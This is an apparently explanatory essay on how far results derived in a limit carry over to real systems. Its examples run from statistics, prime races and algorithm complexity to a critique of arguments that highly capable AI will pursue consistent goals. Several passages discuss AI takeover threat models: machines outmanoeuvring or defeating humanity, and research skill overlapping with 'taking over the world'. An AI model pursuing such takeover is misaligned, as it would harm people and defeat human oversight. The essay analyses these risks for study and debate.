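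A result derived in a limit applies to a real system if it still holds when we change the details that the limit left out. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* similarly argues that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system when both belong to the same universality class.

The test applies to one property at a time. Water and carbon dioxide share the critical exponent β, but we can't infer the critical temperature of one from that of the other. The changes must also cover the ways real systems differ, at the sizes and distances where we want to use the result. For AI systems, these include differences in design and training.

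## How large is large enough in statistics, number theory and computing

A lump of metal has far more atoms than it needs to behave almost like an infinite one. Statisticians, number theorists and computer scientists also rely on limits, and they can often work out how large n must be before a limit theorem becomes useful. Sometimes a few dozen is enough, but sometimes n must be larger than the number of objects in the universe.

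### How fast averages become normal

The grouped waiting times and coin tosses approached the normal curve because of the *central limit theorem*, which covers averages of n independent measurements from any source with a finite variance. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Andrew Berry supplied one in 1941, and Carl-Gustav Esseen did so independently in 1942. Let σ be the typical spread of a single measurement and ρ the average cube of its distance from the mean. For every value x, the true probability that the average is at most x differs from the normal curve's figure by no more than

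0.4748 × ρ / (σ³√n)

Irina Shevtsova proved in 2011 that the constant 0.4748 works, and Esseen had shown that nothing below 0.4097 does.

For a fair coin, ρ/σ³ is 1, so the bound for 100 tosses is 0.047. The largest actual error is 0.040. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 2,255 tosses. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, such as a rare side effect of a drug, ρ/σ³ is about 31.6, and the same guarantee takes about 2.25 million trials.

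No single sample size makes the normal curve a safe approximation for every source of data, although for any one source the convergence is uniform over the values x. However large n is, an event with probability 1/n has about a 37 per cent chance of never happening in n trials, while the normal curve gives 16 per cent.

The bound also limits only the absolute error. The chance that 100 tosses all come up heads is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the normal curve gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. This estimate is about ten million times too high, but the difference is still far smaller than 0.047. Anyone estimating the chance of a rare disaster needs a bound on the relative error.

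### Hodges's estimator

In 1951 the statistician Joseph Hodges found an estimator that seems unbeatable if one looks only at limits. Suppose each of n measurements equals an unknown number θ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usual estimate of θ is the average of the measurements, which has a mean squared error of 1/n. Hodges's estimator equals the average unless the average is within n^(−1/4) of 0, in which case it equals 0.

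If θ = 0, the average is typically within 1/√n of zero. For large n, this is well inside the cutoff, so the estimator almost always equals 0, the right answer. If θ is anything else, the cutoff eventually shrinks well below |θ| as n grows, and the estimator almost always equals the ordinary average. So in the limit, Hodges's estimator is better than the average at θ = 0 and as good at every other θ.

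The table gives the mean squared error of Hodges's estimator divided by that of the ordinary average. A ratio above 1 means the ordinary average is better.

| n | θ = 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | practically 0 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000,000,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

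In both columns for nonzero θ, the ratio rises steeply before falling to 1, its limit. The closer θ is to zero, the later and higher the peak. With 10,000 measurements the cutoff is 0.1, so if θ is 0.1, the estimator wrongly gives 0 about half the time.

With more data, the problem occurs at values of θ closer to zero and gets worse. When θ is half the cutoff, the ratio is roughly √n/4, which is 25 for 10,000 measurements and 2,500 for 100 million. The sample size needed depends on θ, so someone who doesn't know θ can't tell whether the sample is large enough.

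Statisticians repaired the theory by comparing estimators at the worst θ within a few multiples of 1/√n of a given value, and only then letting n grow, rather than fixing θ first. Jaroslav Hájek and Lucien Le Cam proved that no estimator can beat the ordinary average by this standard, and Hodges's does far worse. Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed in 2008 that the same problem recurs in newer estimators that set small effects to exactly zero. These can look ideal in the limit, yet can be very inaccurate when an effect is small but real.

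### The primes overtake their estimate

Number theory has a more extreme example. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A very good estimate of it is the logarithmic integral,

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t

and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as x grows. *Prime Number Races* gives the figures for x = 10¹⁰, where there are 455,052,511 primes and the estimate is too high by 3,103, or about 0.0007 per cent.

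In the nineteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that li(x) was always slightly higher than π(x), the number of primes up to x, and he checked this up to 3 million. Mathematicians long conjectured that this was true for every x, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the difference π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often. Computations have nevertheless confirmed Gauss's observation for every x up to 10¹⁹, as Revers (2025) notes in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*.

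Littlewood's proof gave no number by which the first reversal must occur. His student Stanley Skewes found one in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and a larger one in 1955 without that assumption. Later mathematicians replaced these enormous bounds by calculating where a reversal happens. *A Still Sharper Region Where π(x) − li(x) Is Positive*, by Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel, gives the sharpest location in Revers's history of the problem.

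| Year | Mathematicians | A reversal occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Littlewood | somewhere |
| 1933 | Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis | below 10^(10^(10^34)) |
| 1955 | Skewes | below 10^(10^(10^964)) |
| 1966 | Lehman | near 10¹¹⁶⁵ |
| 1987 | te Riele | near 6.66 × 10³⁷⁰ |
| 2000 | Bays and Hudson | near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ |
| 2015 | Saouter and colleagues | near 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever find this reversal by counting primes. No one has proved that it is the first. Revers lists places where an earlier one might occur, including some near 10¹⁷⁹ and 10¹⁹⁰. The approximate sums there fall just short of the required level, but Revers warns that plots of these sums can miss the true height of a peak.

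The reversal comes so late because of a formula that Bernhard Riemann discovered. The logarithmic integral estimates a weighted count, in which each prime counts as 1, the square of a prime as ½, the cube as ⅓ and so on. As an estimate of the primes alone, it is therefore too high by about half the number of primes up to √x. At x = 10¹⁰ that is about 4,800. The actual excess is 3,103 because of a further set of terms, which behave like waves:

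(π(x) − li(x)) × ln x / √x ≈ −1 − Σ 2 sin(γ ln x)/γ

Here γ runs over the numbers 14.13, 21.02, 25.01 and so on, which come from the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves have to add up to more than 1. The largest wave has a height of only 0.14 and the next 0.095, and even if the 20 largest peaked together, their sum would fall just short. Littlewood proved that enough waves do eventually line up. Under some assumptions about the zeros, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that π(x) is ahead for only about 0.000026 per cent of values of x, measured on a logarithmic scale.

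Skewes's first bound, from 1933, assumed the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. Skewes's bound therefore holds unconditionally, though it had long been obsolete.

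The proof does more for the estimate itself. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld had shown that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards, the gap between π(x) and li(x) is less than

√x × ln x / 8π

At x = 10¹⁰ this bound is about 91,600, some 30 times the real gap, but it is guaranteed to hold at every x anyone might use. Littlewood's theorem can't be used to decide whether π(x) or li(x) is larger at a 15-digit x, but calculations settle that. Those calculations were poor evidence about what happens eventually, since they agreed with the wrong conjecture 10¹⁹ times in a row.

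### Counting a computer's steps

Computer scientists describe the speed of a method by how its number of steps grows with the input size, n. A method takes O(g(n)) steps ("big O of g(n)") if there are constants C and n₀ such that it takes at most C × g(n) steps for every n ≥ n₀. The notation does not specify C or n₀. The number of steps usually means the *worst-case complexity*, which is the largest number that any input of size n can require.

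Sorting shows why this is useful. A simple method for sorting a list of n items compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, which takes about n log₂ n steps. For a million items, n² is 10¹² and n log₂ n is about 2 × 10⁷. At a billion steps per second, the simple method takes about 17 minutes and merge sort takes about a fiftieth of a second.

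The constants hardly matter here. The *crossover size* is the size at which the asymptotically better method becomes faster. If each step of merge sort took ten times as long as a step of the simple method, the crossover size would be about 59 items. If it took a thousand times as long, the crossover size would still be about 13,700. Programmers therefore use a simple method for short stretches of a list and merging for the rest.

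### Galactic algorithms

A *galactic algorithm* is one that nobody will ever use because its crossover size is too large. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan introduced the name in 2010. The best-known example multiplies whole numbers.

The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to O(n log n log log n) using the *Fourier transform*, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. They conjectured that the best possible was n log n, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieves it.

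Harvey and van der Hoeven's proof uses the new method only for numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, and an ordinary method for anything smaller. The exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸, so the threshold itself has about 2 × 10³⁸ decimal digits. Harvey and van der Hoeven chose it to make the proof simple, and a more careful version could lower it. But the gain at practical sizes would still be small, because log log n grows so slowly. It is about 5 (in base 2) for numbers with a billion bits, so even if the constants were equal, the new method would be only about five times faster.

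In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The multiplication algorithm disproved the conjecture that n log n is the best possible. Mathematicians had widely believed that conjecture, according to a note Harvey wrote that month.

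On 24 November OpenAI went further and settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) reports that the minimum for a signal of n points is about n√(log n) operations, and that the result has a proof in Lean. The usual method takes about n log n. For a million points, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so a method that reached the minimum would be about 4.5 times faster than the usual one if the constants were equal, and slower if its constant were five times as large. A tenfold gain at equal constants would require a signal of 2¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10³⁰.

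### An exponent of 1.9992

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a, starting from the smallest and largest numbers and moving inwards. This takes about n² steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and the *3SUM hypothesis* held that it could not be lowered. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still described it as a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

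One of their co-authors, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, helped refute it eight months later. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and finds the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in a network in O(n^2.9995), where the standard method takes n³. Claude discovered the original algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

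The new algorithm relies on earlier work that translates both problems into questions about tables of numbers. Multiplying a table with N rows and D columns, where D is much smaller than N, by one with D rows and N columns gives a product with N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Calculating these one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and calculating the whole product takes at least N². Fast methods for the whole product repeatedly break it into smaller products. Alman and Vassilevska Williams skip every smaller product that no needed entry depends on, which reduces the total to O(N²/D^0.063) steps.

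The saving is small at any realistic size. This version of the bound requires N to be at least D¹⁸, so even a table with 10¹⁸ rows can have at most ten columns. With ten columns, D^0.063 is 1.16, a saving of 14 per cent before counting the constant.

For 3SUM itself, if the constants are equal, the standard method takes n^0.0008 times as many steps as the new one, or 1.7 per cent more for a billion numbers. The new method would halve the work only at n = 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶. If its constant were twice as large, the two methods would take equally many steps at that size, and if it were a thousand times as large, they would do so at 10³⁷⁵⁰. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the actual constants as "enormous" and the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form.

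The result matters for theory because the 3SUM hypothesis was a claim about the limit, that no exponent below 2 was possible. An exponent of 1.9992 refutes it as completely as 1.5 would. Theorists had shown by *reductions*, which translate one problem into another, that a lower exponent for 3SUM or for shortest routes would mean lower exponents for many other problems. They had mostly read these results as evidence that all the problems were hard. Now the same reductions yield faster algorithms, including ones for packing a knapsack with the most valuable items and for comparing the folded structures of RNA molecules.

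Some reductions translate 3SUM into another problem but not the other way round, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM doesn't give a faster one for the other problem. This is the case for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, although the main reason for thinking that no faster algorithm exists no longer holds. Other hypotheses have not been refuted, including one about satisfying a list of logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Nobody knows a general method for that problem that is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

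Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that others can improve the exponents, and they left out slightly better but more complicated versions of their method. A later method might be practical, but the standard one is still the better choice for solving 3SUM today.

### Does complexity limit what AI can do?

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI systems will never be much more capable than people. *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size n. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that every exact method for solving NP-hard problems becomes impractically slow in the worst case as n grows, but no one has proved this.

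In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen criticizes the following argument. Most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or harder, so humans and machines can solve only small instances of them. Even the best AI will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than people do. Slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

The arithmetic behind this is correct. The table shows the largest input that a method can handle in 10¹² steps and in a million times as many.

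| Steps required | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n log₂ n | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 |

If a task really takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster adds only 20 to the size it can handle.

The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes, applied similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. In Naam's model, a team of intelligence 1 does one unit of work a year, and an AI of intelligence 2 does two. Two units are enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could therefore design, in a year, a new AI only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

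Naam's conclusion depends on giving the AI only one year. By the same rule, the team needed four years to build an AI of intelligence 2. In four years that AI does eight units of work, enough to build a successor of intelligence 2.83. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows at a roughly steady pace. This counts against a sudden explosion of intelligence, the main idea Naam was disputing, but it doesn't imply an upper limit. Branwen also objects that Naam holds resources fixed, when a capable system could obtain more computers.

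Branwen disputes each step of the general argument, starting with the claim that NP-hard tasks are out of reach. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, inferred from complexity theory that people who work on the hardest problems "need never fear for lack of work". But he also cited chess and Go as games that computers play better than anyone, and Branwen points out that these games are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant. Branwen also lists theorem proving among the supposedly intractable tasks, yet Claude found the 3SUM algorithm and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

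Part of the explanation is that a worst-case result describes the hardest inputs, which may be rare. Quicksort, another sorting method, takes about n² steps on the worst lists but about n log n on typical ones, and programmers use it widely. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, is NP-hard. Yet researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points, for which the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point, that complexity results mainly concern the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions.

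People also rarely need the best possible answer. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from shortening its route by that much, and finding the shortest tour could take far more computing than all the work done up to that point.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easy. Suppose each condition in a list is satisfied when at least one of three yes-or-no variables has a specified value. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than that is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies all the conditions. This too is a worst-case result.

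Constant factors matter more for comparing people with machines than for classifying problems. A person and a computer may face the same exponential growth in the work a problem requires and still differ in speed by a factor of billions. Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems efficiently. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution. Physics limits the speed of any computer, but complexity theory gives no reason to think human brains are near that limit.

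Small advantages can also have large effects. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each of 10,000 independent rounds of a game wins more rounds than they lose about 98 per cent of the time. Complexity theory has no bearing on how far real advantages compound, which depends on the task.

Branwen's objections defeat the general argument, though particular tasks can still be out of reach. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key would take about 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion guesses per second, so an intelligent attacker would look for another way in. Branwen lists some that the US National Security Agency has used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, such as tapping cables, hiding bugging devices in computers intercepted in the mail and exploiting software flaws.

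## The argument from the limit of intelligence, premise by premise

Complexity theory does not stop AI systems from becoming far more capable than people, but it offers no clue to how such systems would behave. People use intelligence-limit arguments to predict that, and most of these arguments need four premises:

1. We can order AI systems by a capability parameter, such as computing power or general intelligence.
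2. Beyond some point on that scale, or at an ideal endpoint, agents have a certain property, P.
3. The systems we want to know about are far enough along the scale.
4. Those systems are on the path that leads to P.

So these systems have P, or very nearly have it. In the example of circular preferences among tea, coffee and juice, P is having consistent preferences.

An argument of this form works for a litre of water. The parameter is the number of molecules, and P is a change in density at the boiling point that is too steep to distinguish from a jump. Experiments show that 3 × 10²⁵ molecules are enough for P to hold, and we can reach that number by adding molecules at a fixed density. An argument about AI needs similar support for each premise.

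### One scale or several

Counting molecules puts every quantity of water on a single scale, but capability has many dimensions. If one AI system is better at chemistry and another at persuasion, neither is more capable overall. Averaging their scores would rank a system that scores 9 and 3 equal to one that scores 3 and 9, even though the two might behave very differently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the subject in writing, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. When Ngo asked what "cranking up" an AI meant, Yudkowsky gave a definite parameter, the number of steps and processors used to run the same program. He added that not every system has such a parameter. The game-playing program MuZero could search further ahead with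 more computing power, but the language model GPT-3 could not. Later language models can use extra computing power to reason for longer.

Developers can also increase computing power, training data and the length of training tasks separately. The result may depend on which grows fastest, as it does when two limits do not commute.

### A threshold for each conflict

"Conflicts between preferences disappear as capability grows" can mean either that each kind of conflict disappears above its own threshold of capability, or that all conflicts disappear above a single threshold. Only the second meaning lets us conclude that some finite system is fully consistent.

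Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of conflict, and kind number k disappears at capability 2ᵏ. An agent with capability 1,000 is free of the first nine kinds, since 2⁹ is 512, but still has all the others. Every kind eventually disappears as capability grows, yet an agent with any finite capability still has infinitely many kinds left. The convergence is not uniform, and the same is true of the curves xⁿ.

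"Nearly consistent" is ambiguous too. Suppose an agent with capability c faces c² choices and makes a fraction 1/c of them inconsistently. At c = 10 that is 10 choices out of 100, and at c = 1,000 it is 1,000 out of a million. The share of inconsistent choices tends to zero while their number grows without bound. People who argue from the limit of intelligence rarely give a rate, so we usually cannot tell whether they mean that the share of inconsistent choices tends to zero or that the number does.

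### Ideal reasoning as a Carnot engine

Yudkowsky calls the property P *consequentialism*, by which he means steering events towards particular outcomes. A cat is a simple consequentialist because it ends up with a mouse from many starting positions. For Yudkowsky, the property depends on the work a system does, not on how it thinks, so a plan that would reliably bring about some unlikely result is consequentialist whoever or whatever produced it.

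An obvious objection is that no real mind is an ideal reasoner. Yudkowsky compares this to an inventor's claim that a new engine needn't obey thermodynamics because it isn't one of "those Carnot engines you saw in the physics textbook". Human minds contain only fragments of ideal reasoning, but in Yudkowsky's view they get results "only insofar as they shadow consequentialism".

A Carnot engine is an ideal engine that takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and releases the rest at a lower temperature. With both temperatures in kelvin, the share of heat that any engine can turn into work is at most

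1 − T_cold/T_hot

The bound is 40 per cent for an engine working between 500 K and 300 K. Suppose the engine takes in 100 joules at 500 K. This lowers the entropy of the hot body by 100/500, or 0.2 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the cold body must gain at least as much, which takes 0.2 × 300 = 60 joules of heat. At most 40 joules are left for work.

The calculation does not depend on steam, pistons or fuel, so it holds for every heat engine, including ones that nobody has invented. An engine more efficient than the calculation allows could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes. Yudkowsky gives this example of an impossible machine in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, an essay that treats the second law as closely related to the laws of probable reasoning.

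An engine that reaches the bound delivers no power. It has to take in and release heat without any difference in temperature, and as in Norton's example of reversible heat transfer, that would take forever. In a simple model, heat flows into and out of the engine at a rate proportional to the temperature difference, equally easily on both sides, and the engine has no other losses. If η is the efficiency, its power is then proportional to

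η × (500 − 300/(1 − η))

| Efficiency | Power as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 98% |
| 22.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 39% | 13% |
| 40% | 0% |

The power is greatest at an efficiency of 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), or about 23 per cent. F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn published this formula in 1975 and compared it with real power stations. For a coal-fired station at West Thurrock in England, Carnot's bound was 64 per cent, their formula gave 40 per cent and the measured efficiency was 36 per cent. For a Canadian nuclear reactor, the three figures were 48, 28 and 30 per cent.

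The reactor was slightly more efficient than Curzon and Ahlborn's formula predicts, which is possible because the formula applies only to engines that meet certain assumptions. No engine can exceed Carnot's bound, but the bound alone would have been a poor guide to either power station's efficiency. To predict that, we also need to know what the engineers were trying to maximize and what constraints they faced. In the simple model, engineers who get better at maximizing power will approach an efficiency of 23 per cent rather than 40.

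The same may be true of AI. Developers select systems that get good results with limited time and computing power, and such systems need not resemble a reasoner without those limits. A law that every mind must obey would limit what any AI can do, but to conclude that advanced AI systems will be close to the ideal, we would also need a reason why training pushes them there.

### Why training might lead to the ideal

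Yudkowsky does offer such a reason in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent that follows expected utility theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky argues that an AI has a reason to follow the theory beyond the fact that textbooks favour it, because an agent that departs from it can lose out. For example, an agent that trades five apples for two oranges, then the two oranges for four apples, has lost an apple and gained nothing. Training that penalizes such losses should make the parts of a system work together better. Yudkowsky calls this a path with "only one destination at its end". Soares compares a plan that works to a laser, whose light waves all keep in step.

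This reasoning supports premise 4, but the pressure it describes may fade before a system reaches the limit. Training can remove only losses that occur during training and are large enough to affect the score. It would put almost no pressure on a conflict that loses the system one apple in a million trades, and none on a conflict that never comes up in training.

Yudkowsky also makes a claim that compares a superintelligent system with people instead of with an ideal reasoner at the limit of intelligence. If we can see a way for the system to get what it wants, we should expect it to do at least that well, because it will not miss a strategy that we have noticed. This gives a minimum for how well the system will do, without requiring its preferences to be fully consistent.

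In their next conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he expected a deep theory of intelligence to make surprising predictions that turn out to be true. Yudkowsky replied that expected utility theory makes correct predictions so familiar that people overlook them. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Ngo thought such examples were too easy to fit after the fact. Yudkowsky was less certain here than about physics. He said that a dispute over thermodynamics would already have ended with a flat statement that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

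The AI researcher John Wentworth later suggested a prediction that biologists could test. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each substance in their metabolism a value such that the bacteria suppress any reaction whose products are worth less than its ingredients. Wentworth had not seen any experiments that tested this. Confirming the prediction would show that evolution can produce this kind of consistency in bacteria, but not that training produces it in AI systems.

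### How far, and by which route

Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky might be right about the limit of increasing intelligence. But he thought the systems that matter most are the earliest ones above human level, and these could still be far from ideal. Humans are also far from ideal, and their upbringing strongly affects how consistently they pursue goals.

Yudkowsky answered that the departures already start to subside between an ordinary person and someone like the mathematician John von Neumann. Ngo later called this one of the weakest parts of the argument. A comparison between a few people does not show how fast the departures subside, and von Neumann's brain came from the same evolutionary process as everyone else's.

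Yudkowsky also proposed a test of capability that does not mention a limit. By a "powerful AI", he meant one that can make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. He expects the first system able to do this to be a dangerous consequentialist. This version of premise 3 is clearer because we could tell whether a system had passed the test, but it leaves open whether a system that passes must have P.

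Some difficult tasks might not require P. Yudkowsky thought an AI could perhaps prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast number of shallow patterns with a lot of search. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it is a general-purpose model, so its success does not show whether a narrow theorem prover could have done the same.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects the rules of thumb inside AI systems to gradually become less shallow. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this in late 2021, Shah thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change, and Soares had already predicted a "phase shift". If the change is gradual, researchers can measure how quickly P develops and estimate how much capability it takes. If it is sharp, measurements on earlier systems may give little warning. A finite system can change abruptly, as water does when it boils,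 but physicists know water's boiling point from experiment.

The route to a limit matters as well as the distance. Norton's capsules and ellipsoids both stretch towards the same infinite cylinder, but their ratios of surface area to volume have different limits. Ngo gave reasons why AI training might produce a different kind of intelligence from the one human evolution produced. People inherit very little of what their parents know, so evolution favoured brains that could learn almost anything from scratch. Neural networks do not face this bottleneck. Ngo also imagined an AI that learns from experiments lasting hours or days. It might do excellent science over those periods but lose track of what it was doing over a month.

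Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. Training an AI to drive red cars will also make it good at driving blue ones, and he thinks scientific research and taking over the world may overlap in a similar way. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold extension surprising. They disagree about how far skills spread beyond training, which researchers can measure for each skill.

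Yudkowsky claimed only that P is the default for advanced systems built with methods like the current ones, not that every advanced system must have it. He said that with enough knowledge, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

Other developments can also make an argument about a limit irrelevant. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson and stressed that a sufficiently capable AI could rapidly improve itself. AI then advanced a long way simply because developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky maintains that his argument was correct about its own subject but that something else happened first. Ngo replied that forecasting with such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

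### Momentum or fitness

In a 2018 essay, Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo called the view that intelligence is like momentum *realism about rationality*, and was sceptical of it.

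The essay came from a conversation about contradictory moral preferences. A friend told Ngo that such contradictions would break Ngo's thinking if Ngo's brain were many times larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still consist of loosely connected parts, as people do, and that there may be no single correct way to scale up a person. The friend had made an intelligence-limit argument, and Ngo disputed its first and last premises.

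The contrast with fitness does not refute realism about rationality. Biologists cannot derive fitness from first principles, but once they have measured it, they can use simple equations to predict how a gene will spread. A theory of rationality could likewise describe how an agent will act, given its preferences, without predicting the preferences themselves.

Shah doubts that there is an ideal reasoner analogous to a Carnot engine. Even if there is, Shah thinks researchers are unlikely to understand it well enough to improve AI methods before someone builds powerful AI in another way. Shah does agree that, other things being equal, more advanced agents should be harder to exploit through circular trades and, if the ideal exists, closer to it. But Shah does not accept that such agents must have simple goals or choose actions by calculating expected utilities.

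The argument depends heavily on what P is. If P means only that some consistent set of preferences fits an agent's behaviour, it may be too easy to satisfy. For example, someone who keeps switching from juice to coffee to tea and back may like variety, which is a consistent preference about a sequence of drinks. If P means pursuing one simple goal in the outside world, knowing that an AI has P would be very informative, but avoiding bad trades is not enough to establish it.

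Ngo, who framed the dispute, has since adopted a view close to the one the essay criticized. In a later comment, Ngo reported having "changed my position dramatically over the last few years" and called for treating fields such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. This change of mind doesn't provide the missing rate or show which training methods lead to the ideal.

### Convergent rationality

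In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger gave the name *convergent rationality* to the idea that unlimited increases in an AI's capabilities bring unlimited increases in its rationality. An AI that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world may still pursue its goals well within that range. Convergent rationality implies that, with enough computing power and experience, such an AI would tend to widen the range, perhaps by acquiring resources or modifying itself. Krueger thought the idea was still too vague to agree or disagree with.

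Krueger also argued that an AI could be very dangerous without being very rational. In one example, a substance copies itself once a minute, using any matter on Earth. If it started as one gram and always had material within reach, it would outweigh the Earth after 93 doublings, or about an hour and a half. Shah replied that developers are trying to increase intelligence, not the speed of copying, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. Krueger answered that intelligence has many facets, and that an AI superhuman in only some of them might outmanoeuvre people and still be less rational than they are.

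They also discussed an agent that always cares about only the next five seconds. As time passes, it starts to care about moments it previously ignored, so it may abandon a plan it has just made. Shah agreed that this makes the agent less rational. Krueger's impression was that versions of AIXI with a limited horizon have the same problem. If so, even an idealized agent can lack consistent preferences over time.

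Krueger's examples weaken the link between P and danger. Someone who rejects the intelligence-limit argument can still think advanced AI is dangerous, but needs other reasons.

### Goals with unknown results

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a 2026 essay, goes further and argues that a superintelligent system would have to lack consistent preferences. It starts from a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind that superintelligence should be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to observers but that observers can learn from. To make discoveries, such a system has to investigate without knowing what it will find.

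The essay's main example is a scientist who looks for alien life. The search could lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting or a Nobel prize. The scientist ranks these outcomes far apart and has no basis for saying which is more likely. According to the essay, the search therefore has no single place in the ranking, so the scientist's preferences are incoherent. Yet searching is not clearly worse than any alternative. Yudkowsky had asked for an example of this kind after the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned in 2023 whether avoiding clearly worse choices requires an agent to maximize utility.

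The example does not show that the scientist's preferences contradict each other. Suppose an invasion is worth −100, a successful search without one is worth 10, and an ordinary research project is worth 5. If the chance of invasion is 0, the search is worth 10, more than the project. If the chance is 20 per cent, the search is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, less than the project. A scientist who cannot narrow down the chance has no settled ranking of the two, but that does not make the scientist's preferences contradictory. If the scientist values searching for its own sake, as the essay suggests, choosing the search fits a consistent preference.

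The essay also describes a more general model in which an AI turns sensor readings into internal variables, learns how those variables relate and ranks possible plans. One commenter could not work out what the model's functions take as inputs or which of their values can vary, so the model adds little to the example.

The example does reveal a possible gap in premise 2. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options, but a system working at the edge of knowledge may often be unable to. A more capable system would be able to make some of these comparisons, but it would also have new investigations to choose among, and the essay gives no reason to expect either effect to outweigh the other.

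## AIXI as the limit of machine intelligence

In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent exactly, which most people who argue from the limit of intelligence never do. His agent, AIXI, chooses its actions by weighing every world that a computer program could simulate. Because the definition is mathematical, researchers can prove what AIXI would do and check how closely real systems resemble it.

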